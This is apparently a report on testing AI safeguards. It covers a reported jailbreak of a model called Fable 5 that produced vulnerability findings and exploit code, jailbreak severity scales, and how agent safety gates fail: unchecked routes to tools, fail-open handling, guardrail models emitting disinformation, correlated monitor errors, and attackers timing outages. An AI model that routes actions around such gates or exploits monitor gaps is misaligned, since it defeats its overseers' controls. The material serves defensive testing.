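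Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was far out of proportion. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that defenders ordinarily ask and need models to answer. Her view calls for some caution because Anthropic chose to share the report with her, but she was one of the few outsiders who had seen it. The trade publication Techzine also considered the bypass minor at most in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, though it admitted that it knew little about the specifics. CNAS treated the severity as unresolved and criticised the lack of any established process for assessing it.

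#### The comparison with weaker models

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. It also tested less capable models on the same vulnerabilities. Some, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the openly available Kimi K2.7, could identify them. All the models Anthropic tested (at least eight, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5) could write the same exploit demonstration.

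This is good evidence that Amazon's researchers had not obtained anything attackers lacked, but weaker evidence about what someone else could obtain with the same technique. A problem that Claude Haiku 4.5 can solve is too easy to show how much more Fable 5 can do.

A more informative test would use vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. Suppose testers use Amazon's technique to ask Fable 5 about 100 of these. If Fable 5 finds none, the technique gives access only to abilities that are already common. If it finds 80, the government was right to worry, even if the report's examples were harmless. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but doesn't describe a test like this.

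It also does not say how many attempts each weaker model needed, or how many false findings came with the correct ones. An attacker who has to sort one real flaw from 200 false ones gets much less help than one who receives only the real flaw.

### Why some bypasses are harmless

Anthropic's case that the bypass was minor also depends on how it sets its classifiers. It makes them block many requests that are probably innocent so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company calls these blocked but probably innocent requests the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

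Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request in the safety margin, or sometimes to an ambiguous one. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of them. In Anthropic's view, every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June was minor. FAR.AI's 1,500 prepared attacks did not produce a universal jailbreak.

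The office could also give its gate a safety margin by having it block every payment to a new account. This would stop many frauds, but also many payments to honest suppliers. An employee who found a way to pay an honest new supplier would have bypassed the gate without causing any harm. A wider margin makes more of these harmless bypasses possible, so a cautious developer could receive more bypass reports than a careless one. Counting the reports without grading their severity would make the cautious developer look worse.

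Severity is hard to judge because the developer sets the boundary of the safety margin, and can set it after seeing the bypass. Fable 5 was already back when Anthropic first published a detailed list of what the model's classifiers should block. In that list, Anthropic classed finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find as low-risk, a category that largely overlaps with the safety margin. Most of Amazon's report consists of findings of this kind.

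The severity of the exploit code is harder to judge. Anthropic later listed exploit development as high-risk, and expects Fable 5 to block it. The list makes an exception for abilities that other models share, but only for finding vulnerabilities. The harm was probably small, because a demonstration isn't necessarily a usable attack and weaker models could write the same code. But by the standard of that list, the classifiers seem to have missed exploit code they should have caught.

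### What "over 99%" means

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the export controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on July 1. By Anthropic's account, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

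According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may provide information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. This is useful evidence that the repair works against one known technique, but several things about the figure remain unclear.

- The number of cases. By the rule of three, the claim needs about 300 test cases without a single bypass. Anthropic doesn't give the number.
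- The effect of repetition. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. What that attacker gained would depend on whether the answers that get through are really as vague as Anthropic expects.
- The effect of changing the technique. Anthropic aimed the classifier at a behaviour, which should generalise better than blocking particular words. But the published figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported.

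A fuller test would report separate block rates for exact repeats of Amazon's examples, rewordings by people who had not seen the classifier's training data, and different approaches to the same goal. If the classifier blocked 99% of the repeats but only 60% of the different approaches, it would have learned the examples better than the behaviour they illustrate.

Anthropic also acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often. Even a small increase can affect many people. If a similar repair raised the office gate's false alarm rate from 0.4% to 0.6%, it would block about 2,000 more harmless actions a month. The firm might accept those extra blocks to stop a serious fraud, but not to stop a trick that thieves don't need.

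Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. Opus 4.8 could also identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so someone who repeats the technique may still learn about them. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the new classifier did little to reduce the harm that Amazon had demonstrated. The classifier is useful for blocking attempts to use the same technique for things that only a Mythos-class model can do, but there is the least public evidence about this use.

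### A proposed scale

Software security specialists have long used a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), to rate the severity of flaws and decide how urgently to fix them. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks need something similar because nobody can eliminate them, so people have to prioritise.

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of such a scale, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

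| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | No gain | Expert-level output, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
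| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain concerns expertise in cyberattacks, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in prompting language models. A jailbreak might take great prompting skill to use but produce output that helps only a beginner at hacking, or it might be easy to use and produce output that helps even a professional.

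The assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. Adding makes sense if the scores behave roughly like logarithms. Suppose the risk is proportional to the product of the gain *G*, the breadth *B*, the ease *E* and the discoverability *D*. Then, apart from a constant,

log(risk) = log *G* + log *B* + log *E* + log *D*

and one more point on any axis multiplies the risk by the same factor. A jailbreak that works on a single vulnerability scores zero for breadth, just as the logarithm of 1 is zero, and still carries some risk. But if there is no gain at all, the product is zero whatever the other factors are. The draft therefore has a special rule: a capability gain of zero ends the scoring, and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

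Assessors may raise the provisional level if they think the sum understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a jailbreak that nobody can fix soon, one that becomes worse when combined with other known jailbreaks, and a single output dangerous enough to require a response by itself.

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0. If the same technique could make Fable 5 find flaws that no other public model finds, it could score as high as 4 for capability gain. The disagreement in June was largely about this score.

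#### The same jailbreak in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. It imagines that someone jailbreaks a model that month and gets it to discover the flaw when no other tool can. The capability gain is high because an attacker would gain a way into a vast number of systems.

Someone then jailbreaks a present-day model and gets exactly the same answer. The flaw is now famous and every scanner detects it, so the answer adds nothing to what existing tools provide. The capability gain is therefore zero, scoring stops, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

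The 2021 case also shows why the scale leaves room for judgement. If the jailbreak revealed Log4Shell and nothing else, it would score zero for breadth, which would lower its total. But a new and critical flaw in widely deployed software is one of Anthropic's examples of an output that can justify a higher level.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, released Version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware noted in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that it closely resembles Anthropic's draft, but could not confirm whether Anthropic helped write it. The two frameworks use almost the same four axes, with slightly different names. The Forum groups capability gain and capability scope under severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery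 under likelihood. Adding the two groups gives a final rating from low to critical.

| | Anthropic's draft (July) | Forum's Version 1.0 (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Scored up to 4 | Scored up to 3 |
| Highest capability gain | Expert-level help with severe consequences | About what the model could do without safeguards |
| Broadest scope | Many distinct targets and tasks | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesigning the jailbreak |
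| Influence of capability gain on the result | A zero ends the scoring | Sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest |

Because Anthropic's draft simply sums scores, a jailbreak that adds very little but is public and easy to use could outscore one that gives experts serious help but is hard to find. The Forum's ceiling should limit how far ease can make up for a small gain.

The new definition of the highest gain is easier to test, because a developer can compare the jailbroken model with a copy that has no safeguards. But it makes weak models harder to score. If a jailbreak completely removes the safeguards of a model that is no better than free tools, it could score 3 because it restores everything the model can do, or 0 because it gives attackers nothing new. According to Tom's Hardware, jailbreaks with no advantage over the alternatives are outside the framework's scope, so the score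 should be 0.

When a jailbreak scores zero, the Forum still expects developers to deal with it through ordinary policies and existing security ratings. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test Version 1.0 on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until December 21, 2026. Until then, the Forum advises against relying on Version 1.0's ratings.

### Compared with what?

Both scales depend on a baseline, which is what an attacker could do without the jailbreak. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question, and a year later that choice was central to the argument over Fable 5.

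Assessors have to decide whether the baseline should include other companies' jailbroken models. Suppose three companies' models can all find a kind of flaw that nothing else can find, and someone jailbreaks all three in the same week. If the baseline includes jailbroken models, each company can point to the other two and score its own jailbreak as zero. None then has a reason to hurry, although attackers would lose the ability if all three repaired their safeguards. Assessors could reduce this problem by giving two scores, one that counts jailbroken rivals as available tools and one that doesn't.

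The baseline also rises when criminals get better tools. In November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a freely available AI system that attackers had used against banks, hospitals and government bodies. In some incidents they went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026). A jailbreak that offers only what ARTEX offers now scores lower than it would have a year earlier. That is reasonable if the score is meant to measure how much fixing the jailbreak would help, since attackers could use ARTEX instead. But falling scores don't mean that cyberattacks have become less dangerous.

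Ignoring the baseline would be worse, because almost any useful programming assistant can find some software flaws, and a scale without a baseline would count each flaw toward a serious rating. Assessors should state which tools they compared, how the tools performed and the date of the comparison, so that others can repeat it when the tools change.

### Who assigns the score?

A developer whose model has been jailbroken wants a low severity score, because a high one may bring costly repairs, bad publicity or a government order. The rule that judgement may only raise the level offers some protection, but it applies after the assessor has scored the axes. In Anthropic's draft, a developer who can justify a zero for capability gain needs no other argument for a low severity score.

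Developers also influence what counts as a jailbreak. In a separate case in June, an AI researcher claimed publicly to have jailbroken Fable 5. The company told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something highly dangerous, whereas this one had only got the model to drop its conversational refusals. The technical distinction is sound, since the separate classifiers can still block the answer. But the definition also excludes every harmless bypass, which hides weaknesses that a severity scale is supposed to sort.

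CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, and test them on models from across the industry. This process would have answered the main factual question about Fable 5 without relying on Anthropic's word. CNAS also suggests different severity axes, including depth, which Anthropic's scale lacks. Depth separates jailbreaks that work in a single exchange from those that keep working while an agent carries out a long task. That distinction could matter a great deal to a firm that uses agents.

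Government assessors also have interests, particularly when they must judge a report that has already led their own department to act. Any scoring process can be checked by giving the same 20 reports to several assessors who can't see one another's answers. If one team gives a jailbreak a 0 and another gives it a 3, the teams do not yet share an understanding of the scale, even if its definitions look precise.

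### Harm outside cybersecurity

Both scales cover only cyberattacks, where testers can often check the baseline directly by giving the same program to several tools and counting the flaws each one finds. The comparison is much harder for a jailbreak that reveals information about biological weapons, because nobody can safely test whether the answer would have helped someone build one.

The scales wouldn't help much with the office's fraudulent invoice either. Anthropic places fraud and scams outside the scope of its cyber classifiers unless they involve malware or something similar. An invoice that tricks the assistant into paying a stranger gives the fraudster money but no new hacking ability.

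Kumari reports Microsoft's advice to judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automatic actions, and not by the technique alone. That advice suits this case better. The firm could rate a bypass of the payment gate by how much money a fraudster can take before someone notices, how many kinds of payment the trick works on, and how many people could repeat it. The daily cap already limits the amount, so a fraudster who goes unnoticed for a weekend can take at most $1,000.

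## Testing what happens when the mechanism breaks

The daily cap limits how much a fraudster can steal only while the module that enforces it is running and every payment passes through it. People testing for bypass usually assume both conditions hold, but a safety mechanism can stop working without any clever input. The classifier may crash, or its verdict may arrive too late or make no sense. The server may load an old list of approved payees, the log may lose entries, or an update to the assistant may disconnect the gate. During such a fault, even a clumsy fraudulent invoice can get through, and so can the assistant's own mistakes.

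### Actions that never reach the gate

James P. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, requires a reference monitor to check every access, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. The classifier is too large to verify, but the code around it can be small enough if a few dozen lines hold every payment until a valid approval arrives.

*Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a checker called ARM that aims to meet all three requirements. ARM is the only connection between the model and its tools, it runs as a separate process that the agent can't modify, and it applies fixed rules that people can test one at a time. Whether ARM is the only connection depends on how the customer installs it. If someone later gives the assistant a second login to the bank, ARM no longer checks every payment, even though its code hasn't changed.

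Counting the paths that a safety mechanism checks, and those it misses, shows whether an agent can bypass it. *Governed MCP* (2026) presents a gate built into an operating system, which its author originally claimed covered all 123 paths from agent to system. A new count found 59 paths, of which the gate checked 43. Of the other 16, ten reached nothing that needed a check, but six reached real resources, including functions that fetch data and send messages. The author withdrew the claim and listed the six.

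*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that checks on an agent's tool calls are especially likely to miss routes to a forbidden action. For example, a check may approve a harmless-looking request to run a script, and the script may then contact the bank directly. *AgentBouncer* (2026) therefore checks system calls, the requests any program makes to the operating system to open a file or a network connection, and blocks forbidden ones before they are executed. A check at this lower level can detect a connection to the bank's server, but it may not be able to tell a $12 payment from a $500 one.

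A gate can also detect and deny an action without stopping it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 popular open-source agent programs. In one, a browser agent called skyvern, the policy engine denied a forbidden click in every test run, but the code that performs the clicks never read the decision.

The firm can check for all these problems by comparing the bank's list of executed payments with the gate's list of approvals. A payment without a matching approval means that it bypassed the gate, the software ignored a refusal, or the log lost an entry. This comparison covers every payment instead of a sample, but it reveals a route around the gate only after money has gone through. Testers should also collect every credential that the assistant can reach and try to use each one to pay a test account.

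### Failing open and failing closed

When the gate can't return a decision, the software around it still has to approve or block the action. Programmers often choose to approve it, or "fail open", without realizing it. Weng and colleagues found fail-open handling in 30 of the 40 programs. Google's programming agent Gemini CLI has an optional check that asks a model whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. If the request fails, or the reply is empty or unreadable, the check approves the action. Five of its six exits allow the action. Two later guards would block the action if the check reported an error, but they never do because the check returns an ordinary approval instead.

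*PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that stops programmers from sending confidential data to a coding agent, blocks the prompt after a timeout, a network error, an unreadable reply or a verdict it doesn't recognise. The reasoning is that a leak can't be undone, while a wrongly blocked prompt only inconveniences a developer.

The right choice is less obvious for the office. If the gate is down 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes a month, the assistant will propose about 1,000 actions a month during outages, of which an average of 0.1 will be harmful. Failing open would let through one extra harmful action every ten months on average, while failing closed would hold up about 1,000 harmless actions every month.

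Let *p* be the share of actions that are harmful during an outage, *L* the loss from a harmful action and *c* the cost of holding up a harmless one. Failing closed is cheaper if

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*

When *p* is 0.0001, failing closed is justified only if *L* is more than about 10,000 times *c*. Preventing a $500 fraud therefore justifies it only if each delay costs less than five cents.

But the calculation assumes that outages and harmful actions coincide only by chance. A fraudster who notices that the gate is down, or brings it down by overloading it, will send invoices then. If one action in 100 is harmful during an outage, failing closed is worthwhile once *L* exceeds about 100 times *c*, so the firm should do it even if each delay costs nearly $5. The calculation also treats all actions alike, but the gate could fail closed for payments and still let the assistant file documents and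 draft replies, which people can correct later.

#### Actions that must still work

Failing closed can cause harm too. An employee might spot a fraudulent payment waiting to go out and tell the assistant to cancel it. If the gate is down and every action needs its approval, the software blocks the cancellation, and the payment goes out because the gate had approved it earlier.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) addresses this problem for robots controlled by language models. An authorised person signs a mission that lists the permitted actions, objects and places, and a gate checks each proposed action against it. The gate rejects the action if the signature is invalid, the mission has expired, a field is missing, the information about the robot's state is out of date or the checking software reports an error. A separate policy authorises a few emergency actions in advance, such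 as stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position or calling a person, but allows each only under narrow conditions. The gate must also sit on the only path to the motors, so that if it crashes, the model's unchecked commands can't reach them.

Such exceptions need careful testing because they are also a way around the normal rules. In one early trial, the gate wrongly approved a robot's return to base because the policy didn't require the battery to be low. The gate later rejected all 109 unauthorised actions that two language models proposed in 240 attack trials. However, Chepuri and Srivastava have yet to connect the gate to a robot or a full simulator, so they have planned how it should behave in a crash but haven't measured it.

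The office's emergency list could contain three actions: cancel a pending payment, freeze all outgoing payments and call the person on duty. None of them can send money to a fraudster, although somebody could misuse the freeze to disrupt the business.

#### One study, four kinds of failure

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, July 2026) shows that one system may need several different responses. In the study, a language model proposes new purity targets every five minutes for a simulated distillation column, a tower that separates mixed liquids. A safety gate simulates the next 30 minutes under each proposal and blocks it if the column would break any of nine limits.

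| What goes wrong | What the software does |
|---|---|
| The request to the model times out | Ends the control loop and logs the failure, with no retry and no substitute model |
| The model's reply is unreadable | Asks for up to two revisions, then keeps the last accepted target, or stops if there is none |
| The gate's simulation fails to produce a result | Blocks the proposal |
| The simulation breaks a limit | Blocks the proposal and keeps the last accepted target, or stops if there is none |

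Ending the loop after a timeout suits an experiment, because every result then comes from a known configuration. A working plant would also need a rule for who sets the targets once the loop has ended.

The other responses had problems that only testing could reveal. The gate's simulation never failed in 1,839 checks, so nobody knows whether the code for handling a failed simulation works. Another 51 runs ended because the gate blocked the first proposal and had no earlier target to fall back on. In 50 of them, the required purity was exactly on a safety limit, and the gate rejected the plant's own specification.

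Keeping the last accepted target was not always safe either. When the model drifted slowly away from the specification, the gate accepted the early steps, so the fallback target had drifted as well. In one case the gate then blocked the model from returning to the specification. The office would have a similar problem if its gate failed to load today's list of payees and fell back on yesterday's. That list would still include an account the firm removed this morning because of fraud.

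### Replies that are not verdicts

Some guardrail models produce harmful content when they should be judging it. Young found this in two of the ten models in the comparison described earlier. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B answered like a chat assistant in 13.6% of its responses, and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did so in 11.1%. Some of these answers contained complete disinformation articles or scripts for manipulating people. Young suspects the models fell back on their original training as general assistants.

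The percentages are approximate because they come from an automated search for long, conversational replies, which aren't necessarily harmful. Young checked a sample of the replies by hand.

The damage depends on the software that reads the reply. If the software shows the reply to the user, the guardrail becomes a source of harmful content. If it searches for the word "unsafe" and approves everything else, the original request goes through. Weng and colleagues found a rule of this kind in STORM, a program that writes research articles. STORM asks a model to answer yes or no on whether a topic is appropriate, but it rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No". A refusal to answer therefore counts as approval, as does a lowercase "no".

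A safer rule accepts one exact form of approval and treats everything else as a missing verdict. Testers can check this without running a classifier by feeding the software thousands of empty, truncated and garbled replies.

Even a valid verdict may not stop an action that should be blocked. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gave language models 560 such actions. One model answered "review", meaning that a person should decide, for 47 of them. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those answers counted as catches and 9.8% if they counted as misses. When nobody is there to review a payment, such as at night, the result depends on whether the software holds it or lets it go through.

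### Failures that nobody notices

Unlike a crash, a silent failure produces a confident but wrong output with no error message. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, studied this with a pedestrian detector in a simulated car. In 100 difficult scenes, with rain, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector violated its safety requirement 31 times without any warning. A separate monitor, which checked how steadily the detector recognised nearby pedestrians, caught 29 of the 31. In the other two cases, the detector confidently mistook a pedestrian for something else, such as a statue, and the monitor had no rule to detect this error.

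The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenes. Yang and Wang call this strong evidence of reliability, but their 95% interval for the false-alarm rate extends to 3.6%. A car that braked for no reason in 3.6% of ordinary scenes would be dangerous.

Safety mechanisms can fail silently after an update. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (2026) examines changes in agent software that leave a monitor without the evidence it needs. For example, an update might rename the "payee" field to "recipient", so that the gate receives an empty field and finds nothing wrong with it. The classifier can also change without notice. In 50 of 112 batches in Yang's experiment, the provider ran a different version of one model from the one requested. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was a field that recorded the model version for each call.

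*Monitor-Validity Failures* recommends canary tests, which place a known harmful case at the interface that changed. The test passes only if the monitor receives the case and the right decision reaches the action. The office could send a forbidden payment to a test account every ten minutes, by the same route as real payments, and raise an alarm whenever the gate fails to block it. A disconnected gate could then miss about 230 actions before anyone knew, compared with a million if the test ran monthly.

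### Breaking the gate on purpose

The other faults need tests too. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) observes that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous for engineers to wait for them in a live system. Engineers can instead cause them deliberately, which is called fault injection. Netflix made a version of this famous with its Simian Army, software that disrupted the company's own production systems to test whether they could cope. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents.

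1. List the faults. Testers follow a payment from the incoming email to the bank and ask at each point what would happen if the next component were missing, slow, wrong or out of date.

2. Induce them one at a time. The test system in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) sits between an agent and its tools, models and guardrails, where it can delay a reply, corrupt it or override a guardrail's verdict. It records separately each fault that actually occurred. Without such a record, a test in which the fault never happened would look like a success.

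3. Keep the proposed action the same. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) fixes the model's proposals before the trials begin. Any difference in the outcome then comes from the fault and not from a change in the model's behaviour.

4. Watch the money as well as the alarm. The test fails if the alarm sounds but the payment still reaches the account. It also fails if the gate blocks the payment but nobody receives an alarm, because the firm's claim promises one within a minute.

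5. Confirm recovery. After a restart, the gate should load the current rules and process each waiting payment exactly once. If the bank executed a payment but the confirmation got lost, sending the order again may pay the supplier twice. Old approvals are another risk. Chepuri and Srivastava warn that if a crash restores their system's records to an earlier state, a completed mission may become valid again.

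6. Repeat under load. A gate that restarts cleanly when idle may behave differently with ten checks arriving every second.

| Fault | How testers can cause it | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Stop the classifier during a check | The payment stays blocked |
| Timeout | Hold back the verdict | The payment stays blocked, even if an approval arrives after the deadline |
| Unreadable verdict | Replace the verdict with random text | The payment stays blocked |
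| Stale policy | Load last month's list of payees | The gate notices the old version and refuses to use it |
| Lost log | Fill the disk that stores the log | Payments stop, or a second log records them |
| Disconnected check | Install an update that renames a field | The canary test raises an alarm |
| Route around the gate | Try every available credential | The bank rejects each order that lacks an approval |

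The firm claims at most one unapproved payment per 1,000 faults. By the rule of three, supporting that claim takes about 3,000 faults with no unapproved payments. An automated test that injects one fault every ten seconds would need a little over eight hours. But repeating the same crash 3,000 times would prove little, because software tends to respond to the same fault in the same way. The testers should vary the type of fault, its timing and the payment, though the result will still hold only for the faults on their list.

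Counting the checks in the code cannot replace such tests. In the programs Weng and colleagues studied, 82% of the places that call a language model had checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3% had everything their task required. Most of the gaps were harmless. The researchers identified 60 security weaknesses, triggered 38 and patched those 38. Every patch stopped the original problem, but only 23 also stopped its variants.

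The failed triggers also show that testers should find out why a test passed. For 15 of the 22 weaknesses that never triggered, the model refused to produce the harmful value or the provider's own safeguards blocked it. The check was still missing, and a more compliant model might have exposed the weakness.

### Two checks that fail together

A firm that doesn't fully trust one gate may add another. If each gate misses 5% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of them. In the office, that would reduce the harmful actions that get through from five a month to one every four months.

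The two gates may share a server, a policy file or an underlying model, and a fault in the shared part can disable both. Reliability engineers describe this with the beta factor, β, the share of one component's failures whose cause also disables the other. If each gate misses a share *p* of harmful actions, then approximately

share missed by both = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

| β | Share missed by both gates when each misses 5% |
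|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 10% | 0.70% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 100% | 5% |

Even if only one failure in ten has a shared cause, the joint miss rate nearly triples.

Using different components doesn't guarantee that they fail independently. One proposal for making software more reliable was to have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote on each result. Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification, and each version went through a million tests. The results ruled out independent errors at the 99% confidence level, according to the conclusion quoted by the engineer Jack Ganssle. The versions were individually very reliable, but Brilliant, Knight and Leveson report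 in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990) that several failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict.

Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately. The result covers one program, as its conclusion acknowledges. But a plausible general explanation is that some inputs are hard for everybody.

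#### Language models make the same mistakes

Yang measured this effect for checks on agents' actions. Two language models from Anthropic each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions, or 10.5%. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 1.1% of the actions, but they both missed 29, or 5.2%. When one model missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time.

For two checks with the same miss rate *p*, the joint rate depends on the correlation φ between their errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same cases:

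share missed by both = *p*² + φ*p*(1 − *p*)

The correlation (φ) between Yang's two models was about 0.43. If two office gates that each miss 5% had the same correlation, they would both miss about 2.3%, about nine times the 0.25% expected if they were independent.

Combining a language model with fixed rules worked much better. The rules, a set of 174 text patterns, missed 13.4% of the harmful actions on their own. Together with one of the models, they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. But the rules help only with dangers their writers anticipated. On a set of 87 cases that included cloud administration and databases, the rules missed 46. Yang also stresses that nobody was trying to defeat the checks, and that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

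Larger panels of language models have the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models that judged the same 1,000 items. The number of independent judges they are worth is

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Voting can even be less accurate than using a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

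Buying the second gate from another company may help less than a firm hopes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes when they come from the same developer, but also when they are individually more accurate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), choosing models from different families didn't reliably make their errors independent, and Yang found no clear advantage in mixing vendors.

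The firm should therefore measure the joint miss rate directly. Of 1,200 harmful test actions, about 3 would get past both gates if each gate missed 5% and their misses were independent, compared with about 27 if the gates were as correlated as Yang's models. A test of that size can easily distinguish the two cases. Testing can't support much stronger claims, because, as Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, experiments can't establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

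Deliberate attacks are a separate problem. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) found that safety layers which stopped standard attacks mostly failed when an attack targeted each layer in turn.

### Probability of failure on demand

Industrial engineers rate a protective system by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it won't work when something dangerous happens. Standards such as IEC 61511 divide this probability into four safety integrity levels. Level 1 allows between 1 failure in 10 demands and 1 in 100, and each higher level is ten times stricter.

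Much of the calculation concerns hidden faults, such as a safety valve that has rusted shut. If dangerous faults occur at a rate λ and engineers test the valve at intervals of *T*, a fault lasts on average half an interval before somebody finds it. For small λ*T*, the probability of failure on demand is therefore about

λ*T* / 2

If a valve sticks once in 50 years on average and engineers test it once a year, it has about a 1% chance of being stuck when it is needed. Monthly tests reduce that chance to less than 0.1%.

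The same formula works when updates sometimes disconnect the gate. If this happens twice a year and the firm tests the gate once a month, about 8% of harmful actions will occur while the gate is disconnected. With a canary test every ten minutes, the share falls to about 0.002%, if somebody repairs the gate as soon as a test fails.

The firm shouldn't claim a safety integrity level on this basis, though. A gate that misses 17% of harmful actions when working normally would fail even level 1, however often the firm tests its connection. The levels based on failure on demand also apply only to equipment that has to act no more than about once a year, and the office gate faces about 100 harmful actions a month. For demands that frequent, engineers use the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

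The comparison fails when there is an opponent, because the calculation assumes that dangerous events occur regardless of whether the equipment is working. Pressure in a tank rises whether or not the valve is stuck, but a fraudster can wait until the gate is down, or try a different attack if the gate is working. If outsiders can tell when the gate is down, for example because the assistant's automatic replies change, they can choose a moment when it is certain to fail, even if its average probability of failure over the year is tiny. The firm's testers should therefore check whether someone with only an email address can detect or cause a fault.

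## Testing delay under load and under attack

An outsider may be able to slow the office gate without breaking it. A correct decision is useless if it arrives after the money has been sent, so testers have to measure the gate's response time as well as its accuracy.

The time to intervene runs from the start of a harmful event until the mechanism has actually stopped it. An intervention is useful only if

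time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

Industrial standards such as IEC 61511 call the right-hand side the process safety time, which is the time between a fault in the plant and the accident that would follow if no protective system acted. Suppose a stuck valve would make a tank overflow after 60 seconds. If the gauge takes 5 seconds to register the rising level, the controller takes 1 second and the shut-off valve takes 20 seconds to close, the flow stops after 26 seconds. Engineers often aim to use no more than half the available time, to leave a margin for slow equipment.

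A fraudster can choose how quickly harm occurs, whereas in a tank it depends on physics. An ordinary bank transfer may leave a day to recall the money, while an instant payment leaves seconds. The firm should therefore test against the fastest harm that the assistant's permissions allow.

Yang and Wang, who built the monitor for a simulated car, turn deadlines into formulas that software can check. A requirement to brake within 100 milliseconds of detecting a hazard becomes

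G(hazard detected → F[0, 0.1 s] brake applied)

where G means "always" and F means "at some point within this interval". One late braking is enough to show that the car broke the rule. But this clock starts only at detection. In one of their scenes, glare from a low sun saturated the camera for about 1.5 seconds, and the detector missed a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 21 metres in 1.5 seconds and only 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds.

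### Before, during and after the action

If a gate must approve each payment before it leaves, a slow verdict can't cause a loss, because the software holds the money until the approval arrives. Honest suppliers also have to wait, though. Speed matters for safety once the gate has approved a payment and somebody wants to stop it, which is why the firm's claim includes a two-second limit for a stop order to take effect.

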